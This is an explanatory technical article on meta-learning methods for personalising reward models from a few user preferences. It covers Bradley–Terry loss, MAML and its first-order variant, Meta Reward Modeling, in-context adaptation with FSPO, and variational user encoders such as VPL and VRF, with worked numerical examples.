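# Meta-learning for personalised reward models: adapting one model to individual users from a few preferences

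## Why a single reward model misses individual users

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score and is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use reward models in place of human judges when they train chatbots, because people cannot grade every answer that a language model writes in training. Most reward models learn from the pooled judgments of all users, so an answer gets the same score whoever asked the question. A personalised reward model gives scores that depend on the user, but one person rarely supplies more than a handful of judgments. Meta-learning addresses this by training the model across many users so that a few judgments from a new user are enough to adapt it.

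### What a reward model is for

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions; they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them; then they let the language model write answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took this course to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. (A comparison is one judgment by one user that one of two answers to a prompt is better.)

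A reward model can also be used after training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several candidate answers and the user sees only the one with the highest reward score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) mentions this method alongside RLHF.

RLHF is now only one part of a language model's post-training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. According to Lambert, this leaves preference training to handle largely style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people may want different things in these areas.

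### How comparisons become scores

Nobody hands the reward model a correct score to imitate. It has to work back from choices to scores, and for that it needs an assumption about how the two hang together. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a positive strength s and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

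P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a human judge will prefer the first answer.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices likely. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

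L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and about 3.05 if the chosen answer is 3 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. The model is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word.

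The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so adding 100 points to both scores changes nothing. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one pair of answers scored 101 and 100 and another scored 1 and 0. The loss is the same for both pairs, although the rejected answer in the first scores far higher than the chosen answer in the second. The scores can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but comparing them across prompts means little without some further constraint.

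The usual test, pairwise accuracy, stays within this limit. It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the user's chosen answer higher. Random guessing would average 50%.

The reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt x and an answer y as inputs, but no information about the user. When fitted to everyone's comparisons at once, it is called a pooled reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the pooled and personalised losses side by side. The only difference is that the personalised reward, r(x, y | z), has an extra input z, which stands for whatever the system knows about the user. Most of the technical difficulty is in obtaining z.

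### Seventy users against thirty

Suppose 100 users each compare a short answer with a long one. Seventy prefer the short answer, thirty prefer the long one, and all of them would choose the same way if asked again. Let d be the score of the short answer minus the score of the long one. The average loss of the pooled model is

L(d) = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The pooled model learns a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of short answers.

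This is right for the population, since a user drawn at random will prefer the short answer with probability 0.7, but it is wrong for all thirty users who like long answers. Pairwise accuracy is 70%, an average of 100% for one group and 0% for the other, and none of the hundred users individually prefers the short answer 70% of the time. A best-of-N system choosing between these two answers will show the short one to all hundred users. Reinforcement learning also pushes the language model towards the short answer, though developers commonly add a penalty, as Ouyang and colleagues did, that keeps the model near its starting point.

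A single reward model also fails when users are evenly split. Lee and colleagues imagine one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A model trained on both users' preferences scores the two answers about equally, which helps neither user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with users who want detail and users who want brevity.

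A single Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement, but *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) objects that it treats variation between users as noise around a ranking on which everyone agrees. Some of the variation surely is noise. People misread, or hesitate between answers that are about equally good, and even the contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened and instructed agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But pooled data cannot separate this noise from real differences in preference. If 100 users each picked the short answer with 70% probability, the totals would be the same as if 70 users always picked it and 30 never did. Telling these populations apart requires training data that records who made each comparison and includes several comparisons from the same person.

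A comparison also leaves out how much the choice matters to the person who makes it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, and the students who depend on it lose a great deal so that the others can gain a little. (There may be questions on which a common standard ought to override individual taste, but that is a moral argument, and the pooled loss does not settle it.)

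### Two remedies that fail

Collecting data from more users makes a single reward model more certain of the average but no better for anyone in the minority. In the example, the standard error on the gap of 0.85 falls from about 0.22 with 100 users to about 0.02 with 10,000.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the model, which in pooled data includes the judge's identity. With infinite data, and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers when the judge is a random member of the population. The result holds for any scoring function, so a larger network would not change it without information about the judge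 as an input.

The opposite approach is to train a separate reward model for each user, but a handful of comparisons is too little data for this. One comparison is enough in the toy example, where it settles whether a user likes short answers, but a reward model has to score answers to prompts that the user has never judged. Each comparison also takes effort, because the user has to read both answers. Lee and colleagues note that people in PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on conversations with language models, contributed only 5.7 conversations each on average.

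If a user has picked the shorter answer five times out of five, and the shorter answers also happened to have no bullet points and no friendly opening, then length, layout and tone explain the choices equally well. There is no way to tell from this user's data which of them mattered. Five yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 kinds of user. A model with one adjustable weight for each of 4,096 features of an answer (the size of the representation that Xu and colleagues use) can fit practically any pattern of five choices, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned the user's taste. When all of a user's choices point one way, widening the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers always lowers the loss a little further, so the scores grow without limit unless something else restrains them. This is overfitting, where the model matches the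 comparisons it has but fails on new ones.

### Treating each user as a task

Separate models ignore useful information from other users about how people's tastes tend to differ. Suppose that users in the 70/30 population choose against their own taste one time in ten. Before any comparison, a new user has a 30% chance of belonging to the long-answer group. After the user chooses one long answer, the probability rises to 79%, and after two such choices it reaches 97%. Two comparisons are enough here because the number of groups, their sizes and the error rate are already built into the system. Real tastes do not fall into two tidy groups, and nobody can list the groups in advance, so meta-learning tries to extract the equivalent information from data.

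In meta-learning a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply this to reward models by treating each user as a task, and so do Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*. The training procedure splits a user's comparisons into two parts that do not overlap. The support set holds the comparisons used to adapt the model to that user. The query set holds the comparisons kept back to judge the adapted model. For a user with twelve comparisons, the system might adapt on eight and then compute the Bradley–Terry loss on the other four. That loss drives a change in the parameters that all users share, and the procedure moves on to another user. In symbols, training looks for shared parameters θ that minimise

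the average over users u of L(model adapted from θ on support set S(u); query set Q(u)).

The separation between the sets matters. A model that had merely memorised the eight support comparisons would look perfect on those eight, and training would then favour memorising. Judged on the other four, it gains only if the adaptation carries over to new prompts. (Terminology varies: Lee and colleagues, for instance, speak of a reference set and a target set.)

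Cai and colleagues sort meta-learning methods into three families by how they adapt. The first learns initial parameters that a few small updates on the support set can turn into a good model of the user; Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) is the standard example. The second learns an encoder or context reader, a network that takes the user's comparisons as input and produces adapted scores with no further training. Poddar and colleagues use a network that first compresses the comparisons into a short code, while Singh and colleagues use one that reads them as part of the prompt. The third learns a measure of similarity, so the system can treat a new case like the most similar known cases.

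All of these methods share most of what they learn across users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explicitly separates a large set of parameters shared by everyone from a much smaller set for each person, so that adapting to a new user is quick. How the system gets the smaller set depends on whether the user is seen or unseen. Seen users are those whose data the developers used in training, so the system can simply store their parameters. Unseen users supply only a few comparisons after training, and the system must adapt to them from that support set alone. A provider with new customers every day needs a model that works for unseen users, and accuracy on seen users is weak evidence that a model will.

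An unseen user in this sense has still made a few comparisons, which makes this few-shot personalisation. Zero-shot personalisation uses no comparisons from the user and relies on other information. For example, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks answers using a profile built from the user's content, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models that receive a profile or a written persona. The two settings can suit different services, since a shop may hold years of a customer's reviews but no comparisons between answers. For a user with neither comparisons nor a profile, the pooled score remains the best available guess.

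## How MAML adapts a reward model to one user

MAML adapts a model to a new user with one or a few steps of gradient descent on the user's support set. This can be enough because MAML has already trained the shared parameters to perform well after those steps.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML and tested it on curve fitting, image recognition and simulated robots. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, including a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

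### An inner and an outer update

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. MAML takes such steps at two levels. In the inner loop it draws a few users and, for each user u, takes a step on that user's support set S(u):

θ_u = θ − α ∇L(θ; S(u)).

Here θ stands for the shared parameters, θ_u for the parameters adapted to user u, and α for the inner step size. In the outer loop MAML measures how well each adapted model predicts the same user's query set Q(u), and changes the shared parameters to reduce the total loss:

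θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_u L(θ_u; Q(u)).

The outer step size is β. Training then discards the adapted parameters, keeps the new θ, and repeats with other users. Adapting to an unseen user requires only the inner update.

Pooled training would minimise the loss at θ itself, whereas MAML's outer update depends only on the losses at the adapted parameters. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) shows how different these aims can be, using a problem from Finn and colleagues. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and offset, and the network has to predict the whole wave from a few points. The waves average to zero everywhere, so pooled training learns a flat line. MAML's starting point also gives roughly a flat line, but after some gradient steps on ten points the network closely follows the right wave.

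In Finn and colleagues' version of the test, the adapted network could predict half of a wave from points that all lay in the other half. A network pre-trained on all the waves in the ordinary way overfitted the few points it had. Users with opposite tastes pose a similar problem for a reward model, since a model trained on everyone's preferences together scores their favoured answers about equally. A MAML-trained model can start out the same way, as long as its initial parameters let one or two comparisons from the user move the scores in the right direction.

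### Why the outer gradient passes through the inner step

A change in the starting parameters affects the adapted parameters in two ways. It moves them directly, since adaptation begins from a different place. It also changes the slope of the support loss at the starting point, and therefore the inner step itself. The chain rule combines the two effects. For one inner step, the gradient of a user's query loss with respect to the starting parameters is

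(I − αH) g,

where g is the gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters, I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at the starting parameters (its Hessian). The term αH accounts for the change in the inner step. Finn and colleagues describe this as "a gradient through a gradient".

Software computes the product of H and g in an extra backward pass through the network, so it doesn't need to write out H, which would have a billion billion entries for a network with a billion parameters. This still takes time and memory, and it needs more of both as the number of inner steps grows.

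First-order MAML leaves out αH and uses g alone. It still measures the query loss after adaptation, but treats the inner step as a shift that would be the same from any starting point. Finn and colleagues compared the two versions on a test where a network must tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one picture of each. The full version reached 48.7% accuracy and the first-order version 48.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. With five pictures of each kind, the two were practically equal. Dropping the extra pass made the network computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that second derivatives may matter little because networks of this type are almost linear over short distances.

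Nichol and colleagues give another reason why first-order MAML works. They expand the expected outer gradient for small α and find two main parts. One is the gradient of the pooled loss, which moves the parameters towards a good average model. The other moves them towards values at which gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions. When they do, a step that improves the model on some of a user's comparisons also improves it on the rest, which is what few-shot adaptation requires. First-order MAML keeps both parts, but with one inner step the coefficient of the second is α, compared with 2α in full MAML.

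First-order MAML ignores how the inner step depends on the starting point. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), this introduces a bias that cannot be eliminated. Whether the bias matters depends on α and the curvature of the support loss, and the image tests are only a rough guide to whether it matters for preference data.

### Earlier uses: film ratings and robots

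Recommender systems faced the problem of new users, known as the cold-start problem, before chatbots did. *MeLU* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2019) treats each user of a film or book service as a task and uses MAML to predict ratings. Its network turns descriptions of the user and the item into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and passes these through further layers to predict a rating. The inner loop changes only these later layers, keeping the embeddings fixed to make learning more stable, while the outer loop trains the whole network.

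On MovieLens, a public set of film ratings from 1 to 5, MeLU's average error for new users was 0.79 after one inner step, compared with 1.07 for each of two other methods. Four more steps hardly changed MeLU's error. The other methods predicted ratings from profiles and item descriptions, so some of MeLU's advantage may simply come from using the new user's own ratings.

In the same work, Lee, Im and colleagues ran a small live test of which films to ask a new user about. They favoured well-known films whose ratings would produce a large inner gradient, reasoning that these reveal most about a person's taste. They gave 39 people a list chosen this way and 45 people a list of popular films. The first group knew fewer of the films on their list (5.3 on average, compared with 10.9) but rated the resulting recommendations higher (4.29 on average, compared with 3.94).

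A single starting point may not suit every user. The survey *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes successors to MeLU that adjust the starting point to a user's profile or preferences, and one that keeps several starting points and picks whichever does best on the support set after adaptation. The method can also fail when data is sparse. *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (2022) compared recommenders on Amazon-style shopping categories and found that MeLU did well on books but badly on CDs. The suggested cause is meta-overfitting, where the shared parameters fit the training users too closely to help with new ones.

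Work in robotics brought MAML closer to today's reward models by using comparisons instead of ratings. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022), a person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, adds up the scores, and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two totals. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to earn a high score.

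Hejna and Sadigh first trained the reward model with MAML on ten earlier tasks, such as opening a window, each with 25 variations and 6,000 artificial comparisons per variation. For a new task, the system alternated between training the robot and collecting comparisons. After each round of comparisons, it reset the reward model to its MAML starting point and adapted it again on all the comparisons collected so far. Resetting matters because MAML prepares one specific set of parameters for rapid adaptation. A version that continued training from the previous round's parameters generally did worse.

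On six new simulated tasks, the method needed a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, an earlier method that used no prior data. It solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time. A formula supplied the preferences in these tests. PEBBLE had needed as many as 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is 1,250, still far more than a chatbot user would supply.

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with people. Four users taught a simulated arm to reach a target, using 48 comparisons per training run, and all four got better results than with PEBBLE. Performance began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's choices agreed with the true goal. The clips the reward model was most uncertain about often looked identical to people, so Hejna and Sadigh let users skip them and chose more of the clips at random.

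In this work, a "task" is a job for the robot, and the person conveys a goal that has a correct answer. The results support using MAML with pairwise comparisons, but they don't show whether people's tastes have enough in common for it to work across users. Hejna and Sadigh expected training from scratch to do better than adaptation if a new job differed greatly from the earlier ones. The same problem would arise with a user whose tastes are unlike anyone else's.

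### Meta Reward Modeling

Adapting every parameter of a language model for every user would take a lot of compute and may be unnecessary. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) found that MAML's success on standard benchmarks came mainly from features that the tasks shared. A simplified version that changed only the final layer in the inner loop performed just as well. The study mostly used image benchmarks, but combining shared features with a small adapted part also suits reward models, where a large network can represent the answers and a few numbers can represent the user.

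Meta Reward Modeling, or MRM, takes this approach. Cai and colleagues begin with a reward model that others have already trained on pooled data, from the openly available Skywork-Reward series. It turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and MRM leaves this part frozen. On top of it sit K small scoring functions φ₁ to φ_K, the basis reward functions, which all users share. The reward for user u is a weighted sum of their scores:

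r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

The numbers w_u1 to w_uK are the user weights. Training determines what each basis function measures. One might mostly reward detail and another might mostly reward plain wording, but the functions are unlabelled and need not match any quality a person could name.

All users start from the same weights w₀. In the inner loop only the weights change:

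w_u = w₀ − α ∇_w L(w₀; S(u)).

The outer loop then uses the query losses to update both w₀ and the basis functions. The basis functions affect a query loss both by scoring the answers in the query set and by determining how far the support comparisons move the weights. The full outer gradient includes both effects.

For one support comparison the inner update has a simple form. Let d be the list of differences between the basis scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, in that order. The model gives the user's actual choice a probability p = σ(w₀ · d), where w₀ · d is the weighted sum of the differences. The update is then

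w_u = w₀ + α(1 − p)d.

The weights move in the direction of the preferred answer, and they move further when the model had given the user's choice a lower probability. With the basis functions held fixed, this is logistic regression with K inputs, started from learned weights and stopped after one step, which also limits overfitting.

Cai and colleagues use two basis functions, one inner step, and two users in each outer update. They put 10% of each user's training comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set. Some of their tests on Reddit TLDR, a dataset in which people judged summaries of Reddit posts, allow 100 training comparisons per user, so ten are used for adaptation and ninety for judging the result. The small support set resembles the few comparisons available from a new user, and the large query set gives a steadier measure of whether the adaptation worked.

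Two basis functions allow only very limited personalisation. Doubling both weights doubles every reward gap but changes no ranking, so as long as both weights are positive, only their ratio determines which answers a user is predicted to prefer. This makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in a small support set, but it can represent differences among users only along one scale. In Cai and colleagues' own tests on real people's choices, MRM's advantage over a pooled model was about one to two percentage points.

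### One comparison worked through

Suppose the first basis function scores detail and the second scores plain wording. Both starting weights and the inner step size are 0.5. A new user compares two answers and picks the one that scores 1 point lower on detail and 2 points higher on plain wording, so d = (−1, 2).

At the starting weights the preferred answer leads by

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5,

which gives the user's choice a probability of σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. The remaining probability is 0.378, and the update is

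w_u = (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.378 × (−1, 2) ≈ (0.311, 0.878).

The user has never seen the next two answers, which respond to another prompt. The first scores 1 point higher on detail and 0.6 points lower on plain wording, so the differences, first answer minus second, are (1, −0.6). At the starting weights, the first answer leads by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. At the adapted weights, its lead is 0.311 − 0.527 ≈ −0.22, so adapting to a single comparison has moved the second answer ahead.

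An accidental click would have moved the weights further. If the user had clicked the wrong answer in the support pair, d would have been (1, −2), and the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.378. The weights would have moved to about (0.811, −0.122), and the first answer's lead in the new pair would have grown from 0.20 to 0.88. Choices that contradict the starting weights produce the largest updates, and one comparison cannot show whether such a choice reflects an unusual taste or a mistake.

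During training, the second pair would belong to the query set, and the system would know the user's choice. Say that the user does prefer the second answer. Preferred minus rejected, the differences are then (−1, 0.6). The adapted model gives this choice a probability of 0.554, and the query loss is 0.591, down from 0.798 at the starting weights. The gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights is

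g = −(1 − 0.554) × (−1, 0.6) ≈ (0.446, −0.268).

First-order MAML would use this gradient unchanged. An outer step moves against the gradient, so it would lower the first starting weight and raise the second.

The full version also needs the second derivatives of the support loss. For one comparison they are p(1 − p) times the products of the differences in d. Here p(1 − p) ≈ 0.235, so

H ≈ 0.235 × [1, −2; −2, 4],

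with a semicolon between the rows of the matrix. Multiplying g by I − 0.5H gives about (0.331, −0.037). The full gradient still lowers the first starting weight but almost leaves the second alone.

| Outer gradient for this user | First starting weight | Second starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | 0.446 | −0.268 |
| Full MAML | 0.331 | −0.037 |

Repeating the adaptation with the second starting weight raised from 0.5 to 0.6 shows why. The preferred answer in the support pair now starts with a lead of 0.7, so the inner step is smaller. After adaptation, the second weight is only 0.054 higher than in the original run, rather than 0.1 higher, and the first weight is 0.023 higher, which works against this user. The query loss falls by about 0.004, whereas the first-order gradient predicts a fall of 0.027. The support comparison would have raised the second weight anyway, so raising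 it in advance gains little.

This is the gradient from one user. Gradients from users who like detail would push the starting weights the other way, and the outer loop reaches a compromise between them. The resulting weights act much like a prior in Bayesian statistics, since they describe a user about whom nothing is yet known.

The step size of 0.5 makes the effects easy to see, but it is far larger than the learning rates Cai and colleagues report, which are 0.001 for PRISM and 0.005 for Reddit TLDR. They also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter according to the size of its gradients. If Adam starts afresh for each user, its first step changes every weight by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. On PRISM, one such step would move each of the two weights up or down by 0.001, so every user would end up with one of only four possible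 sets of weights. In the example, this would change the lead of 0.20 by less than 0.002.

The outer loop can compensate by learning basis functions that produce much larger scores, so that a small change in weights has a visible effect. MRM also allows more than one step when it adapts to a new user. Still, it is unclear from the published settings how much of MRM's accuracy comes from adapting the weights and how much comes from the shared basis functions.

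### Giving more weight to hard users

An outer loop that simply adds up query losses can improve by serving common tastes better while a few users remain badly served. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the plain sum with what they call the Robust Personalization Objective. It multiplies each user's query loss L_u by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the loss:

Σ_u σ((L_u − τ) / γ) L_u.

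The threshold τ separates easy users from hard ones, and γ controls how gradual the change between them is. Cai and colleagues set τ for each batch so that half of its users count as hard, and they set γ to 0.5.

For a batch of two users with query losses of 0.4 and 1.2 and a threshold of 0.8, the multipliers are σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31 for the first user and σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 for the second. Both users still influence the shared parameters, but the second has more influence relative to the first than in a plain sum.

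A simpler rule would set the multiplier to 0 for every user whose loss is at or below the threshold and to 1 for everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe this hard filter first, then soften it because it can make training unstable and reduce overall accuracy by favouring the most difficult cases. With two users per batch, the hard filter would discard half of the data in every update. It would also make a user's influence depend on tiny differences in loss. At a threshold of 0.8, users with losses of 0.79 and 0.81 would get multipliers of 0 and 1. Under the soft rule, they get 0.495 and 0.505.

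Making γ very small is no substitute for the hard filter, although the two formulas look almost the same in that case. In Cai and colleagues' tests a γ close to zero did worse than hard filtering, which in turn did worse than γ = 0.5. They suggest that a small γ disturbs the size of the gradients, and the formula bears this out. The multiplier itself depends on the loss, so differentiating the objective (with τ held fixed) multiplies a user's ordinary gradient by

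m + L_u m(1 − m) / γ,

where m is the multiplier. For a user exactly at the threshold of 0.8, this factor is 0.9 when γ is 0.5 but 20.5 when γ is 0.01. A few users who happen to fall near the threshold would then dominate the update.

Even the soft version identifies hard users unreliably. In a batch of two, the user with the higher loss counts as hard, so the same person can be hard in one batch and easy in the next. Larger batches would better show who is hard to serve across the whole population, but Cai and colleagues found that overall accuracy fell as batches grew.

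A high loss also has more than one possible cause. The user may have an uncommon but consistent taste, in which case extra weight could help the basis functions represent it, or the user may have chosen carelessly. Someone who picks at random has an expected loss of at least 0.69 under any reward model, because random choices can't be predicted. However long training continues, the objective will give this person more weight than a consistent user with a loss of 0.4, even though the random comparisons contain nothing to learn. To judge whether favouring hard users is fair, it would help to know how many of them have unusual preferences and how many are merely inconsistent, which can't be determined from the query loss alone.

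## Other ways to adapt a reward model from a few comparisons

MRM stores a few weights for each user and finds them with a gradient step on the user's comparisons. Other methods store the comparisons themselves, a compressed code, or a change to part of the network, and several of them adapt to a new user without gradient descent. What a method stores limits what it can represent about a person, and the computation it uses to adapt affects how much a service spends to add each new user.

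### Comparisons in the input

In-context adaptation places the user's past comparisons in the model's input, ahead of the new prompt, and changes no parameters. Language models can already pick up patterns from examples in their input, and FSPO (few-shot preference optimization), the method of Singh and colleagues, trains them to do this with preferences. At each training step, the procedure draws a user, puts N of that user's comparisons in the input, and holds back others. It minimises

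the average over users u of L(held-back comparison | the N comparisons in the input).

FSPO uses the same support-and-query objective as before, but the model reads the support comparisons instead of running an inner loop on them. MAML adapts by a gradient step, whereas FSPO's network learns how to adapt during training, which is why Singh and colleagues class FSPO as black-box meta-learning.

FSPO has no separate scoring model. It trains the language model that writes the answers and derives a score from that model's probabilities. Let π(y | x, S) be the probability that the trained model writes answer y, given prompt x and the user's comparisons S, and let π_ref(y | x) be the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. The implicit reward is

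r(x, y | S) = β log [π(y | x, S) / π_ref(y | x)].

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely scores 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.30. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) introduced this kind of reward and fits it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Singh and colleagues also give the loss of a variant called IPO. If h is the log ratio for the chosen answer minus the log ratio for the rejected one, the IPO loss is

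(h − 1/(2β))².

The reward gap is βh, so this loss is lowest when the gap is 0.5, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Singh and colleagues treat N comparisons as an N-bit description that can represent up to 2^N personas or reward functions. They deliberately use only this narrow description, arguing that it can help a model trained on artificial users work for real ones. A list of choices looks much the same whether a program or a person made it. But N comparisons usually carry less than N bits. In a population where 70% prefer the short answer, one choice between short and long carries at most 0.88 bits, and a second question about length adds little.

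In an optional step called user description rationalization, the model first writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then answers the prompt with both the description and the comparisons in its input. To train this step, Singh and colleagues take descriptions the model has written, mark the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as preferred, and apply the same preference loss. People can read the description and see where it is wrong. However, training this step requires a true description of every user, which is easy to supply for artificial users but hard to obtain for real ones.

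Long inputs are slow to process, but a more basic problem is that nothing in the network's design forces it to use the labels showing which answer was chosen and which was rejected. A model can predict fairly well from the topics and wording of past answers alone. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in such inputs, most of the predictions they checked stayed the same.

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) adapts to groups of people instead of individuals. It trains a separate transformer for the adaptation and leaves the language model unchanged. For each training group, it uses a random number m of the group's n recorded preferences as context, and the transformer predicts the remaining n − m. A change to the architecture can make the predictions independent of the order of the context, which is useful because the order of the preferences shouldn't matter.

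### A code for each user

An encoder reads the comparisons once and compresses them into a short list of numbers, z. The system stores z and can discard the comparisons. Later work of this kind follows Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues.

VPL's encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean for the best guess about the user and a variance for the uncertainty. Training draws a code z from this distribution, and a second network, the decoder, uses it to score answers as r(x, y, z). Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the user's choices averaged over every possible code, but that average is an integral with no practical solution. VPL instead maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

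E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | S) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p, a fixed prior distribution over a user's code before any comparisons are seen. This penalty discourages the encoder from giving each training user a precise code far from all the others. With the penalty and the random draws, the decoder also trains on codes between those of known users, where a new user's code may fall.

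The penalty can also stop the model from personalising. For a one-number code with a standard normal prior, a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.25 incurs a penalty of 0.82. In the 70/30 population, knowing a user's taste perfectly would reduce the average loss on one comparison by 0.61 at most, so the penalty outweighs the benefit if the code is used to predict a single comparison. If the code helps to predict ten, the total reduction in loss easily exceeds the penalty. When the reduction is too small, training can settle on an encoder that returns the prior for everyone, and the reward model becomes a pooled one. This is called posterior collapse, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that VPL suffers from it when feedback is sparse.

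The fitted gaps between rewards may be far larger for some users than for others. This does not affect pairwise accuracy, but it makes reinforcement learning harder when one policy serves all users. Poddar and colleagues therefore derive the rewards from a pairwise classifier, which keeps them bounded.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) extends VPL to general preference data. Its decoder joins the code to a representation of the answer and passes both through a two-layer network. At test time it sets the variance to zero, so scores depend only on the mean and not on the encoder's uncertainty, and the same user and answer always get the same score.

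A simpler encoder uses no random draws. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, build on neural processes, a family of networks that learn to predict a whole function from a few of its values. One network h₁ encodes each comparison separately, and another, h₂, turns the average of these encodings into the user's code:

z = h₂((1/N) Σⱼ h₁(yⱼ⁺, yⱼ⁻)).

A decoder then uses z to score new answers. Because the encodings are averaged, the comparisons can come in any order and number. Kobalczyk and colleagues vary the number from 0 to 10 in training, so the model also learns a default for users who have supplied none. But the average doesn't reflect how many comparisons went into it. If every comparison has the same encoding, one gives the same code as ten, although ten are much better evidence of a settled taste.

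In a second version, a network reads the user's comparisons and outputs multipliers that directly scale the language model's internal parameters, so the model adapts to that user without a separate reward model.

### From uncertain codes to user weights

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, combines VPL's encoder with the shared basis reward functions of MRM. Each comparison enters the encoder as two parts, the average of the chosen and rejected answers' representations and the difference between them. The average captures what the answers have in common, and the difference changes sign if the user's choice is reversed. The encoder turns each comparison i into a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and VRF multiplies these Gaussians together to describe the user:

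σ_u² = 1 / Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²), μ_u = σ_u² Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ².

Lower-variance comparisons get more weight, and each additional comparison reduces the combined variance. Suppose one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another gives −1 with variance 4. The combined mean is 0.6 and the combined variance is 0.8. A plain average of the two means would be 0.

To obtain user weights, VRF gives each basis function k its own Gaussian in the same space and measures how far the user is from it:

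W²(u, k) = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / D,

where D is the number of dimensions. This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, divided by D. A softmax then converts the distances into positive weights that add up to 1, with the nearest basis function getting the most. If there are two bases with means of 1 and −1 and equal spreads, the user in the example gets weights of about 0.92 and 0.08 at a softmax temperature of 1. The system computes all this in one forward pass, with no fitting.

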